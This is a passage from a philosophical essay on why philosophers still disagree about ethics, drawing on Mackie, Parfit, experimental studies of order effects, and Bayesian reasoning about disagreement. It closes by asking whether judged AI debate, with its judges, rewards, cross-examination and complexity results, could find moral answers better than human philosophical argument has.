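On the no-single-answer explanation, nothing draws opinions together. Chalmers compares objective truth to a magnet for convergence, and has some sympathy with the view that ethics lacks one. The explanation need not cover every moral question. Even a moral realist can allow that some disputes have no answer because the terms are vague or because the conflicting values have no common measure. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, defends a strong form of realism and doubts that realists should rely much on this explanation. If there is no fact about whether abortion is permissible, then those who say it definitely is and those who say it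 definitely isn't are both mistaken, which leaves more error to explain than if one side were right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) raises the related doubt that competent philosophers ought to notice when a question has no answer and stop taking sides.

The institutional explanation is that philosophers could agree more but have little to gain from it. A young philosopher makes a name by objecting to a well-known view and hardly ever by confirming it. Chalmers mentions that philosophy may reward disagreement more than the sciences do and tolerate more dissent, but he finds it hard to believe that such things account for the whole difference between the human genome project and the mind–body problem. They are more convincing alongside another cause. If premises are easy to deny and the profession rewards philosophers for denying them, nearly every premise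 will have someone who denies it.

### Mackie's argument from disagreement

J. L. Mackie argued for the no-single-answer explanation in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). He was an error theorist, meaning he thought that no moral claim is true. Teachers often shorten his argument to the claim that people disagree because there are no objective moral facts, as a lecture handout on MIT OpenCourseWare does. Mackie's own version is more careful and has roughly four steps.

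1. People disagree deeply about morality, both between societies and within them.
2. Their opinions are easier to explain as products of how they live than as mostly distorted perceptions of objective values.
3. So moral opinions do not track an objective moral reality.
4. So moral opinions give us no good reason to believe in such a reality.

Mackie illustrates step 2 with monogamy. He says people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. Scientists disagree too, but Mackie attributes their disagreement to speculation based on inadequate evidence, and he thinks moral disagreement has a different source.

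One reply to step 1 is that much apparently moral disagreement is about nonmoral questions. Two people may agree on what would justify the death penalty and disagree only about whether it deters murderers. Societies that treat their dead differently may disagree about what happens after death. Enoch accepts that there is less moral disagreement than there seems to be, but finds it incredible that there is none. A Nazi would not come to support human rights just by learning more about the physiology of pain. The split among philosophers over the footbridge case supports Enoch, because everyone who hears the case is given the same facts, including that pushing the man will save five people.

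Realists usually rely more on their reply to step 2, that ordinary human failings explain the disagreement just as well. David Brink emphasises that most people have not reflected on their moral views systematically. Russ Shafer-Landau, like Thomas Nagel, points to self-interest. Enoch illustrates this with Singer's argument about famine relief. Anyone who accepts the argument must either give away most of their money or regard themselves as morally dreadful, so people have a powerful incentive to find a flaw in it, whether or not there is one. Self-interest would also explain why people disagree more about ethics than about mathematics, where they usually have less at stake. It also predicts who will take which side, and Enoch remarks that it would have been surprising if the American South had thought slavery wrong while the North thought it acceptable.

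This is a persuasive account of disagreement among the general public, but it explains less about disagreement among philosophers. They are also deeply divided about the nature of time and the meaning of proper names, and it is hard to see what anyone stands to gain from a theory of proper names. Mackie could also accept much of what Enoch says, since people's interests are part of the way they live.

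The last step is also open to doubt because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mackie's explanation is neutral on whether moral facts exist. People in a monogamous society, for example, might have picked up the correct view by luck. His explanation could remove some of the grounds for believing in moral facts, but only as part of a wider theory that also explains why people sometimes agree. A realist could even accept step 3 and still hold that moral facts exist but nobody has access to them. Enoch thinks this would be very little comfort to a realist. Someone who wants a moral oracle would be no better off than if there were no moral facts, because argument still could not reach the answers.

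Another reply is that Mackie's argument proves too much. Philosophers disagree about metaphysics and the theory of knowledge as stubbornly as they do about ethics. If stubborn disagreement shows that there is no truth about right and wrong, it should also show that there is no truth about whether numbers exist or whether an action can be both free and determined. Shafer-Landau finds that implausible, since either there are such things or there aren't. The argument may even defeat itself, because philosophers also disagree about whether disagreement counts against moral truth.

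This is a good reply to Mackie, but pessimists about AI debate can largely accept it. They need only claim that arguing is a poor way to find the truth, and it isn't absurd to think the same about metaphysics. There may be a fact about whether numbers exist that nobody will ever establish by argument. Pessimists have more trouble with the charge of self-defeat, because they too rely on a philosophical argument, though its main premise is a track record.

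Philosophers' track record is poor. If exactly one of the three main theories of right action is true, at least 63% of respondents in the 2020 survey failed to endorse it, however long they had spent studying the arguments. This holds whether the cause was limited ability, different starting points or professional incentives. The figure doesn't show whether better arguers would do better.

### Would people agree under ideal conditions?

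Michael Smith and Derek Parfit both thought that people would agree about morality if they reasoned well enough. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith argues that what a person has reason to do is what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. Such a person would know all relevant facts, have no false beliefs and have made their desires coherent. Smith expects fully rational people to converge on the same desires about what to do in any given situation, and he thinks the existence of moral facts depends on this convergence. He mentions the present agreement about slavery as grounds for optimism.

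In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argues that people would have similar moral beliefs if they knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, understood the arguments and were free from distorting influences. He saw the possibility of disagreement under these ideal conditions as a serious threat to his moral realism, though he did not think that agreement makes moral claims true. In much of the book, he tries to show that the best versions of three rival theories coincide. He had suggested earlier, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), that it was too soon to give up hope of agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his view was that people had pursued secular ethics for only a short time, and that religion had held back moral inquiry much as it held back science before the scientific revolution.

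Critics object that people with different starting points could reason perfectly and still disagree. Suppose Anna and Ben both believe that one should always save the greater number, and that it is wrong to push a man off a footbridge to save five others. When somebody points out that these beliefs conflict, Anna, who is surer of the principle, decides that pushing the man is right after all. Ben, who is surer about the case, gives up the principle. They agreed before they heard the argument and now disagree, though both have coherent views and neither has made a logical or factual error.

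Smith or Parfit could say that either Anna or Ben is still missing something, which further reflection on other cases would reveal. They may be right, but Ben's disagreement with Anna can't be the only evidence that he is missing something. So optimists must say in advance what counts as good conditions for moral reasoning, and philosophers disagree about that too. For example, many think emotion distorts moral reasoning, while others think it can help people see what matters.

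Studies of actual disagreements have not settled the question. Certain kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett attributed the difference to a Southern "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses to minor insults. Many of the South's early settlers were descended from herders, for whom a reputation for retaliation deterred cattle theft. John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich tentatively argue that Southerners and Northerners might well still disagree about harsh responses to insults under ideal conditions, since their disagreement does not seem to come from ignorance of the facts. But nobody knows what either group would think after long and systematic reflection, and Brink counts the lack of such reflection among the failings that keep people from agreeing.

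If Smith or Parfit is right, it makes no difference in the end whose reflective equilibrium AI debate aims at. Irving and Askell do not assume that either is right. On their view, a debate about the footbridge might properly reach one answer when Anna judges it and the opposite answer when Ben does.

### How far should disagreement move the odds?

Enoch observes that how good an explanation of moral disagreement seems depends partly on what one already believed about moral truth. Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, makes this precise, and here it is applied to two hypotheses. The first is that moral truth cannot be found by argument, either because there is none or because it exists but argument cannot reach it. The second is that it can be found by argument, but human philosophers have been too limited to find it. The figures that follow are illustrative,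 since nobody has measured them.

Suppose someone begins by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely. They judge that lasting disagreement has a probability of 0.95 if argument cannot find moral truth, and 0.70 if it can but humans are limited. To update, they multiply their starting odds by the ratio of these two probabilities:

(0.50 / 0.50) × (0.95 / 0.70) ≈ 1.36

Odds of 1.36 to 1 are about 58 to 42, so two thousand years of disagreement have moved this person by eight percentage points.

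The next table shows how the resulting probability that argument cannot find moral truth changes as we vary the probability that limited humans would still disagree. The figure of 0.95 stays fixed.

| Starting probability that argument cannot find moral truth | Limited humans still disagree: 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 25% | 44% | 70% |
| 50% | 51% | 58% | 76% | 90% |
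| 80% | 81% | 84% | 93% | 97% |

An optimist who starts out 20% confident that argument misses moral truth and a pessimist who starts at 80% will end at 25% and 84% if both accept the figure of 0.70, so they remain almost as far apart as before. To get from even odds to 90%, someone has to believe that if humans could find moral truth by arguing, there was only a one in ten chance that they would still disagree by now. Whether that is reasonable depends on how limited humans are and how hard the questions are, and the disagreement alone can't settle either.

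Counting each unsettled question as separate evidence for the pessimist is justified only if the failures to settle them are independent. In that case, ten questions that each multiplied the odds by 1.36 would turn even odds into about 21 to 1, or 95%. But if human limits kept philosophers from settling one question, the same limits probably kept them from settling the other nine, and the ten together may be little more evidence than one.

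Lasting disagreement is no better at separating the four explanations. Suppose each explanation starts at 25%, and the probability of lasting disagreement is 0.95 under the starting-points and no-single-answer explanations, 0.80 under the institutional explanation and 0.70 under the limited-debaters explanation. Their probabilities then end up between 21% and 28%. This is to be expected, because people proposed these explanations to account for the disagreement and would not have proposed one that made it unlikely.

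Evidence that fits one explanation much better than another would be more useful. For example, people who have more time to think might turn out to agree more. Suppose the probability of this finding is 0.60 if humans are merely limited and 0.20 if argument cannot find moral truth. The odds that argument cannot find moral truth would then fall from 58:42 to 31:69. With these numbers, at least, this one finding would outweigh the whole history of disagreement.

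### Does progress have to mean agreement?

Some philosophers doubt that philosophy has made as little progress as its lasting disagreements suggest. In a post on OUPblog, Daniel Stoljar distinguishes the topics of philosophy, which last for centuries, from the questions people ask about them, which change. In 1960 Quine asked how words can have meanings, given that behaviour must determine what they mean but fails to. Most philosophers and cognitive scientists now reject the assumption that behaviour must determine meaning, so Stoljar counts Quine's question as solved, although people still study meaning. If he is right, surveys of current questions don't measure this kind of progress.

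Stoljar's example is less encouraging for anyone who wants moral answers. Philosophers disposed of Quine's question by rejecting one of its assumptions, but they still have to work out what does determine meaning.

In a 2017 paper on philosophical agreement, Bryan Frances argues that philosophers who disagree about a theory often agree on which considerations count for and against it, and on what would follow if certain other claims were true. For example, a consequentialist and a deontologist can agree that the footbridge case is a problem for consequentialism. A judge might learn such things from an AI debate even if the verdict were unreliable. Herman Cappelen, also writing in 2017, questions whether the evidence shows that philosophers have failed to converge.

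Keren, in *Disagreement, Progress, and the Goal of Philosophy*, doubts that optimists should rely much on finding hidden agreement. He grants for the sake of argument that philosophers rarely converge, but denies that this means they have made little progress. In his view, the main goal of philosophy, if it has one, is to understand its problems, and people can come to understand a problem better without agreeing on the answer. In a recent survey that Keren cites, 46.6% of philosophers thought philosophy had made a little progress and 41.7% thought it had made a lot. Chalmers agrees that understanding has greatly increased, but thinks that settling for it means accepting a lesser goal.

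Keren may well be right about philosophy, but his defence does not support the case for a moral oracle. He points out that someone can know an answer, for instance from being told it, with little idea of why it is true. A moral oracle is supposed to provide that kind of knowledge. If argument gives people understanding without answers, AI debate might be more useful for teaching ethics than for deciding moral questions.

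Agreement might even be a bad sign. Helton (2022), in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, asks readers to imagine two large and long-lived communities of philosophers. In one, nearly everyone agrees on the big questions and argues about the details. They might all think that morality is about maximising pleasure but disagree about which version of this view is best. In the other, no consensus lasts. Helton thinks the first community obviously falls short of the ideal in some way, while the second might not. She concludes that either philosophers who agree are defective in some way, or philosophers' current methods are too crude to produce philosophical knowledge, however much work is done with them.

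Helton's argument relies partly on an intuition that she admits some philosophers do not share. Those who share it may just be assuming that the first community silences its dissenters, though Helton believes she can rule this out. If she is right, we have reason to doubt that AI debate can give us moral answers, whether agreement is a defect or philosophers' methods are too crude. If agreement is a defect, we should be suspicious of debates that always reach the same verdict on how to live. If the methods are too crude, AI debaters that argue as philosophers do will have the same problem, however capable they become.

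## Were human philosophers too limited to settle the questions?

If philosophers still disagree because humans are too limited, even the best-trained philosophers should make mistakes when they judge moral cases, and those mistakes should be large enough to account for much of the disagreement. Researchers have tested professional philosophers for such mistakes since about 2010 and have found many, but it is much less clear that the mistakes explain the disagreement.

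### The same cases in a different order

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, asked professional philosophers and two comparison groups to judge pairs of imaginary cases. One pair was Switch, the runaway trolley case, and Push, the footbridge case. Respondents rated each action on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. Some saw Switch first and others Push. The order should not affect the ratings, since the facts of each case stay the same.

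The order of the cases made a considerable difference. When Switch came first, 54% of the philosophers gave the two actions the same rating, and when Push came first, 73% did. People who have just condemned the push tend to condemn the switch as well, but people who have just approved of the switch don't then approve of the push and instead decide that the cases differ. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that this pattern is general, and that judgments shift only when people consider a normally acceptable action straight after one they find unacceptable.

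The order of the cases also seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to use someone's death as a means of saving others than to cause the death as a side effect. It would explain why one may switch the trolley but not push the man. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of the philosophers who saw Switch first later endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. The experiment also included a pair of cases about moral luck, such as a drunk driver who hits a girl and one who hits a tree. Of the philosophers who saw both pairs in the order that encourages people to draw distinctions, 70% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% of those who saw both in the opposite order. Schwitzgebel concludes that philosophers' skill in such cases lies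 mostly in finding principles to justify verdicts that have other causes.

In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to eliminate the order effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. They asked half of the respondents to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These respondents took about twice as long as the rest and were less likely to rate the two cases alike (39% against 54%). Reflection did change their answers, but there was no sign that it reduced the effect of order.

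Expertise didn't help either. The table gives the share of philosophers who rated the two cases alike. The 2012 figure for ethics PhDs comes from *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* (Schwitzgebel 2011). In the 2015 experiment, half the respondents saw a version of Push in which a lever drops the victim onto the track.

| Philosophers who rated the two cases alike | Switch first | Switch second |
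|---|---|---|
| All philosophers, 2012 | 54% | 73% |
| Ethics PhDs, 2012 | 50% | 75% |
| Professors specialising in ethics, 2015 | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers, 2015 | 42% | 52% |

The larger shift among the ethics professors in 2015 may be due to chance, since there were only 99 of them. More tellingly, 40% of the philosophers said they had held a stable opinion about these issues before the experiment, but the order affected them about as much as it affected everyone else.

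Wording had an even larger effect than order. The same respondents read about disasters, such as a disease that would kill 800 people. They chose between a programme that was certain to save 200 and one that had a one in four chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save no one. When the options described how many people would "die", 79% of the philosophers preferred the gamble. When the options described how many would "be saved", only 32% did, although the numbers were equivalent. The non-philosophers shifted slightly less, from 83% to 43%.

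The 2015 experiment did not reproduce the result about principles. In it, 59% of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine of double effect, as did 62% of those who saw it second. Only 66 philosophers answered under conditions close to the original experiment's, which is too few for a fair comparison. The choice of cases did influence philosophers' opinions on a less famous principle, about harming people face to face. But the claim that philosophers pick famous principles to suit their verdicts still rests mainly on the 2012 data.

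*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) found a somewhat smaller weakness. The study, whose plan was registered in advance, tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five kinds of misleading presentation. In one case, a man on a pier can make a noise that will draw a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Some respondents read that the noise would result in the five "being saved", others that it would result in the fisherman "being killed". The wording changed laypeople's answers but had no significant effect on the philosophers' answers. Across all five cases, presentation influenced both groups, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Gambles with lives again had the strongest effect on philosophers. Neither group showed any sign of a bias that Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) had reported, in which people judge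 an action differently when they imagine performing it themselves.

Some critics doubt that order effects are mistakes. Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood point out that someone may learn something from the first case that reasonably changes their view of the second. They add that order also affects perception, yet nobody concludes that we should stop trusting our eyes. Schwitzgebel (2015) accepts the point about perception but replies that the size and frequency of the effects are what matter. He thinks experts are unlikely to have learned anything from a brief look at familiar cases. He also cites the shift in opinion about double effect, which he and Cushman measured after everyone had seen all the cases, but that result did not replicate.

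Regina Rini finds the order effects puzzling, because a philosopher who has taught the trolley problem for years should remember what she thinks about it, whatever order the cases come in. Perhaps the people who changed their answers had never formed an opinion, or knew that their opinions wavered and did not build theories on them. The 2015 results count against this explanation, since philosophers who claimed to have stable opinions were no steadier than the others. Rini doubts that the survey question settles the matter, because few professionals like to describe their own opinions as unstable.

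### How much disagreement can these errors explain?

The experiments show that philosophers are less reliable than they think, but this only partly supports the limited-debaters explanation. Showing every philosopher Switch first would remove the effect of order, but on the 2012 figures they would still divide 54 to 46 over whether the two cases are morally alike. If the two groups were about the same size, order accounts for only about 4% of the variation in their answers. Other influences may add to this, such as mood and the company a philosopher keeps, which Schwitzgebel mentions, and someone immune to one influence may well be open to another.

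Unstable judgments also don't obviously produce lasting disagreement. A philosopher may change her mind about a case when it is described differently, but that doesn't explain why she has been a deontologist for thirty years. Such errors could explain lasting disagreement only if they somehow became fixed.

Michael Otsuka suggested in a 2008 paper how that might happen. He discussed Judith Jarvis Thomson's variant of the trolley problem, in which the side track loops back towards the five, so that the trolley would still reach them if it did not hit the one person first. Moral philosophers widely judge that one may turn the trolley. Otsuka wondered whether they think so only because Thomson presented her case alongside the ordinary trolley problem. When he showed students a similar looping case after the footbridge case, most of those willing to give an opinion thought it wrong to kill the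 one. The order in which the cases were first published might therefore explain an intuition found throughout the literature. However, when Schwitzgebel and Cushman took a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem, they found no strong relationship between the order in which the cases appear and the conclusions reached.

Differences in temperament could also keep philosophers disagreeing all their lives. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, found that extraversion influenced judgments about free will even among people who did well on a test of knowledge about the subject. But in a broader study, *The Psychology of Philosophy* (2021), David Yaden and Derek Anderson found that personality and demographic background hardly predicted professional philosophers' views. They gave 314 philosophers the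 questions from Bourget and Chalmers's first survey, along with measures of personality, wellbeing and life experience.

Some other traits did predict philosophers' views after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. Philosophers who were more interested in numbers were more likely to be consequentialists, and those who had used psychedelics or cannabis were more likely to reject objective morality. These links are probably weak, because in a sample of 314 a correlation of about 0.2 can pass a strict test, yet it accounts for only 4% of the variation in answers.

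By comparison, belief in God and opinion on abortion had a correlation of −0.65 in the 2020 survey, which corresponds to about 42% of the variation. Philosophers' other beliefs therefore seem to predict their moral views much better than their personalities or the order of the questions do. We would expect roughly this if people argue from different starting points. The evidence isn't conclusive, because beliefs can also be mistaken, and Byrd reports that philosophers' errors on reasoning tests are related to their philosophical views. Some errors may lead to clusters of mistaken beliefs.

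### Reasoning alone and reasoning with opponents

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think that psychologists have misunderstood what reasoning is for. In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) and *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), they argue that it evolved to help people convince others with arguments and evaluate the arguments they hear. On this account, people look mainly for reasons on their own side because those are the reasons they need to persuade someone. They also save effort by offering a fairly weak argument first and improving it only if the listener objects. But they need to be more careful when evaluating someone else's argument, or anyone could mislead them.

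An experiment by Emmanuel Trouche, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and Mercier (2016) illustrates the difference. Participants solved reasoning problems and gave arguments for their answers. Later they evaluated what they took to be other people's arguments about the same problems, but one was their own. Of those who did not notice, more than half rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it when it was bad.

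So a person thinking alone, or a group whose members already agree, will tend to become more confident without becoming more accurate. People who disagree but want the right answer should do better, because each will catch mistakes that the others miss. The best-known evidence comes from a puzzle about four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7, and the task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the other side. The answer is A and 7, but most people overlook the 7. David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) found that 9% of students working alone solved a problem of this kind, compared with 75% of groups.

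If Mercier and Sperber are right, partiality is less of a handicap for philosophers than it seems, because a philosopher who defends her own theory too eagerly will soon face critics who are just as eager to refute it. Philosophers have criticised one another's theories for a very long time, so if partiality were the main obstacle to agreement, this criticism should have largely overcome it by now.

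However, the groups in the card experiment had an advantage that moral philosophers lack. Once somebody remarks that the 7 might have a vowel on the back, the others can see that she is right. Moral philosophers with different intuitions can understand one another perfectly and still disagree. Mercier and Sperber's account gives good reason to expect critics to find the flaws in one another's arguments, but less reason to expect them to agree afterwards.

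### A profession that runs on objections

Janice Moulton thought that philosophers rely too much on this kind of criticism. In *A Paradigm of Philosophy: The Adversary Method* (1983), she argued that they treat attack by opponents as the best, and often the only, way to evaluate any idea. As a result, they concentrate on claims narrow enough for a single counterexample to refute. But a moral outlook is a system of ideas that depends partly on experience, and no single counterexample tests such a system well. Moulton also complained that an argument aimed at an opponent has to start from premises the opponent accepts, so philosophers neglect considerations that might matter more to someone trying to decide what to think.

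The usual reply is that criticism removes errors, even if it is unpleasant and somewhat narrow. In *Oiling the Wheels of the Philosophy Machine*, Beebee (2025) describes philosophy in a way that fits this reply, though she is not answering Moulton. She compares philosophy with Alexander Bird's picture of science as a large machine that takes in proposals and filters them. Scientists filter their results by peer review and repeated experiments. Philosophers seldom gather evidence, and mostly subject one another's theories to other kinds of scrutiny. Beebee thinks this process is well suited to producing viable theories, meaning theories that are reasonably complete, plausible by the profession's standards and consistent with the available evidence. But on almost any philosophical subject, more than one theory is currently viable.

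Beebee's description supports Moulton's critics only up to a point. Criticism can eliminate a theory that contradicts itself or overlooks an obvious case. But if several theories survive, more criticism of the same kind may just add to what Chalmers calls sophisticated disagreement. Moulton's alternative, judging whole moral outlooks by experience, may lead to even more disagreement, because people's experiences differ.

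Philosophers also divide up their work without a good way to combine the results. Lewis Ross, of the London School of Economics, describes this problem in *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (*Proceedings of the Aristotelian Society*, 2026). Like scientists, philosophers now break large questions into small ones. Someone who wants a consequentialist account of right action has to ask which consequences matter. If the answer is wellbeing, she must ask what wellbeing consists of, whether something can benefit people who don't enjoy it, whether animals benefit in the same way as humans, and how to measure any of this. Each question has its own literature, and one person can't absorb them all. Physicists can combine the answers to such questions because they take most of one another's results on trust. Philosophers tend to think they should work things out for themselves, and that it would be odd to accept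 an answer about right and wrong just because an expert gave it.

As Ross says, this makes much philosophical work look absurd. People spend years on narrow papers meant mainly to contribute to a larger answer, and then nobody uses them to build one. He adds that it is reasonable to wonder whether academic incentives reward disagreement.

Ross's own view is more hopeful. Philosophers who share enough assumptions can form a research community and rely on one another's results. For example, people who agree that policy should maximise wellbeing impartially can trust a colleague's analysis of a health programme without reopening the debate about lying. If their assumptions are true and their methods reliable, Ross thinks they can know the answer to a large question even if other communities reject it, just as someone can know ordinary facts without being able to refute a sceptic. So in a sense,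 philosophers may already have answered many of their large questions.

This would be progress, but it would hardly help an outsider tell which community has the answer. Ross admits that most of the rival communities must be wrong and that any given philosopher probably belongs to a wrong one.

Better incentives would surely help with neglected work, such as checking old arguments and combining results, but they might not bring agreement. Philosophers already disagreed about whether pleasure is the only good in ancient times, when no one needed publications to get a job. Ross also mentions that logicians, social choice theorists and formal epistemologists, who face the same incentives as other philosophers, often agree about whether someone has proved a controversial claim, even when they disagree about much else. In their fields, an objection to a sound proof usually fails in a way that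 everyone can see.

### Is secular ethics still young?

At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit hoped that philosophers might yet agree about ethics, and noted that very few atheists had made it a large part of their life's work before the twentieth century. He named David Hume and Henry Sidgwick, and said the Buddha and Confucius might count. Even the secular philosophers who came after Sidgwick mostly studied the nature of moral claims instead of asking what people ought to do. Parfit thought that many people had studied non-religious ethics systematically only since about 1960, and that nobody could yet tell whether they would come to agree as mathematicians do.

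On that count, the subject was about 24 years old when Parfit wrote and is more than 60 years old now. This is not very long for a hard subject. Newton's *Principia* came 77 years after Galileo first reported his telescope observations. The eleven years between the two surveys of philosophers are too few to refute Parfit, though the trend was not what he hoped for.

But religion can't be what mainly divides philosophers today. Two thirds of the respondents in 2020 were atheists, and 37.0% of all respondents supported the most popular ethical theory. Even if all its supporters were atheists, only about 55% of the atheists would have supported it. Ethics that does not depend on a god's commands also has a longer history. More than two thousand years before Parfit wrote, the Confucians Mencius and Xunzi disagreed about whether human nature is good. Ross, who considers a similar defence of analytic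 philosophy, finds it hard to imagine philosophers reaching a consensus even if they had much longer.

### The same humans agree in mathematics

The success of mathematics and much of science is still the most serious objection to blaming philosophers' lasting disagreement on human limits. Like philosophers, mathematicians are partial to their own ideas and make mistakes that their colleagues overlook. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake. Kempe admitted it, and mathematicians again regarded the problem as unsolved. His limits did not lead to lasting disagreement, because he and Heawood could both see where the proof failed.

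Defenders of the limited-debaters explanation can answer that philosophers lack the proofs and experiments that correct such mistakes in other fields. A physicist who doubts her instrument can check it against another, but a moral philosopher who doubts her intuition about the footbridge can check it only against other intuitions, which Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results suggest may be no more stable. On this view, human limits are a problem only in subjects that lack an independent check.

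This is a reasonable reply, and it can be tested within ethics, because moral philosophers do sometimes have proofs. One of the best-known is Parfit's own. It starts with a world, A, of a million very happy people. Adding another million people whose lives are less good but still worth living, without making anyone else worse off, gives a world, A+, that seems at least as good as A. In a third world, B, the same two million people are all equally well off, and their average wellbeing is higher than in A+ but lower than in A. B seems better than A+, since it has more wellbeing and more equality. So B is better than A. Repeating these steps leads to a vast population of people whose lives are barely worth living, in a world that we must say is better than A. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

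Philosophers broadly agree that the steps lead to the conclusion, so a proof produces agreement in ethics as it does in mathematics. But some deny that adding the extra people makes the world no worse, others deny that "better than" carries over from one step to the next, and a few accept the conclusion. Each position is consistent, and the proof doesn't show which is right.

Mathematicians face the same difficulty when a question depends on which axioms to accept. The continuum hypothesis, the first problem on Hilbert's list, says that there is no size of infinity between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. Kurt Gödel showed that it cannot be disproved from the standard axioms, and in 1963 Paul Cohen showed that it cannot be proved from them either. Mathematicians accept both results but still disagree about whether the hypothesis is true, whether new axioms could settle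 it, and whether it has a definite answer at all. Those who disagree are as able as any in the subject, and they check one another's proofs by the same standards as before.

Anyone who gives this reply accepts much of the starting-points explanation. A proof gets people to agree on what follows from its premises, but it settles a question only for people who already accept those premises. Experiments work similarly, because nearly everyone accepts the instrument readings. If moral philosophers lack a check of this kind because they don't share enough premises, greater intelligence might not provide one.

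Human limits could still fully explain the disagreement if some argument from premises everyone shares would settle it and nobody has been clever enough to find that argument. Mathematicians looked for a proof of Fermat's last theorem for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles found one, so a long search can fail even when there is something to find. But mathematicians treated the question as open until then. If philosophers were in the same position, we would expect most of them to say that they don't know which moral theory is right. Most instead accept or lean toward one, so this explanation also has to assume that they are overconfident. The 2015 experiment gives that assumption some support, since the philosophers who reported stable opinions changed their answers as readily as the rest.

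## How does a judged debate differ from philosophical argument?

Even if philosophical argument doesn't find moral truth, AI debate might do better, because its rules are different. How much each difference matters depends on why philosophers disagree.

### Judges, limits and rewards

In philosophy, the people who assess an argument are often the people it is aimed at, as when Singer's critics decide whether he has refuted them. The judge of an AI debate has no published theory to defend. This should help if Mercier and Sperber are right that people evaluate other people's arguments more carefully than their own. To the extent that philosophers disagree because they are partial to their own views, then, their disagreement is weaker evidence against AI debate. But judges also have moral intuitions before the debate starts. If philosophers disagree because of such intuitions, appointing a judge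 settles the matter only by choosing whose intuitions count. Irving and colleagues expect that people won't have time to judge every debate, so they suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. When human judges disagree on a moral question, the model would presumably learn the verdict of whichever kind of judge was more common in its training data.

A debate also ends, either at a fixed limit or when one side resigns because it expects no further statement to change the judge's mind. The judge can't end it, even when sure of the answer. In the holiday debate, the traveller might have felt sure of Bali until the passport came up, and then sure of Alaska until Bob mentioned the expedited service. An ending guarantees a verdict, which philosophers never get, but the verdict can still be wrong. This difference weakens the inference only if philosophers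 have already heard the decisive arguments and keep arguing anyway.

The difference in rewards could matter more. A philosopher can build a career on a clever objection to a true theory, and the theory's defender may benefit too, by having something to answer. In AI debate, an objection is rewarded only if it sways the judge. If career rewards were the main reason philosophers disagree, we could infer little about AI debate from their record. But because debaters are rewarded for persuading the judge, their rewards favour the truth only as far as the judge does.

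Philosophers often respond to an objection by changing their theory, as utilitarians did when they moved to the two-level version. An AI debater who changes position loses. If Alice had responded to Bali by proposing Hawaii, Bob should have won, because Bali was enough to defeat Alaska. This rule prevents the constant refinement that leads to what Chalmers calls sophisticated disagreement, so it weakens the inference somewhat. The rule also has a drawback, because some old questions rested on a mistake, and philosophers made progress by finding it. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments with human debaters in which the judge decided which of two answers was better, not whether a claim was true, partly because it is hard to say whether "The King of France is bald" is true or false. In that format, a debater could win by answering that the question makes no sense.

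Developers can also hold an AI debater to its earlier answers in a way that is impossible with a person. People who argue in ordinary language can make a vague statement and decide later what it meant. To prevent this, Barnes and Christiano propose saving a copy of the debater each time it makes a statement. The opponent can question the copy later, and the copy can't adjust its answers to fit the debate because it has no record of what was said after it was saved. If a debater has claimed that people must prevent harm, the opponent might ask the copy whether "harm" includes deaths that nobody caused. The judge can then see any conflict between the copy's answer and the debater's present position. If philosophers disagree because they talk past one another, cross-examination weakens the inference from their disagreement to AI debate. It doesn't help when two people mean the same thing by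 "harm", stick to what they said and still disagree about how much of it they must prevent.

### What a judge with little time can decide

Some philosophical arguments may be too long for anyone to follow to the end. There is a mathematical reason to expect AI debate to work better for these.

Computer scientists classify problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. A computation takes polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as its cube. Judges with limited computing power are usually modelled as computers restricted to polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every correct "yes" has a proof that such a judge can check. One example is whether a number has a factor, other than 1, smaller than some limit, because a judge who is given the factor can divide by it. PSPACE is the class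 of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and also questions such as whether the first player would win a game of Go with a limited number of moves if both sides played perfectly. Nearly all computer scientists believe that PSPACE is larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

If a single system gives an answer and a proof, the judge can decide only questions in NP. Irving and colleagues show that with optimal play in a debate, the judge can decide any question in PSPACE, provided the number of statements can grow with the length of the question. In a debate of two statements, the judge in effect finds out whether Alice has a claim that survives every possible reply by Bob. Each further statement adds another layer of claim or reply.

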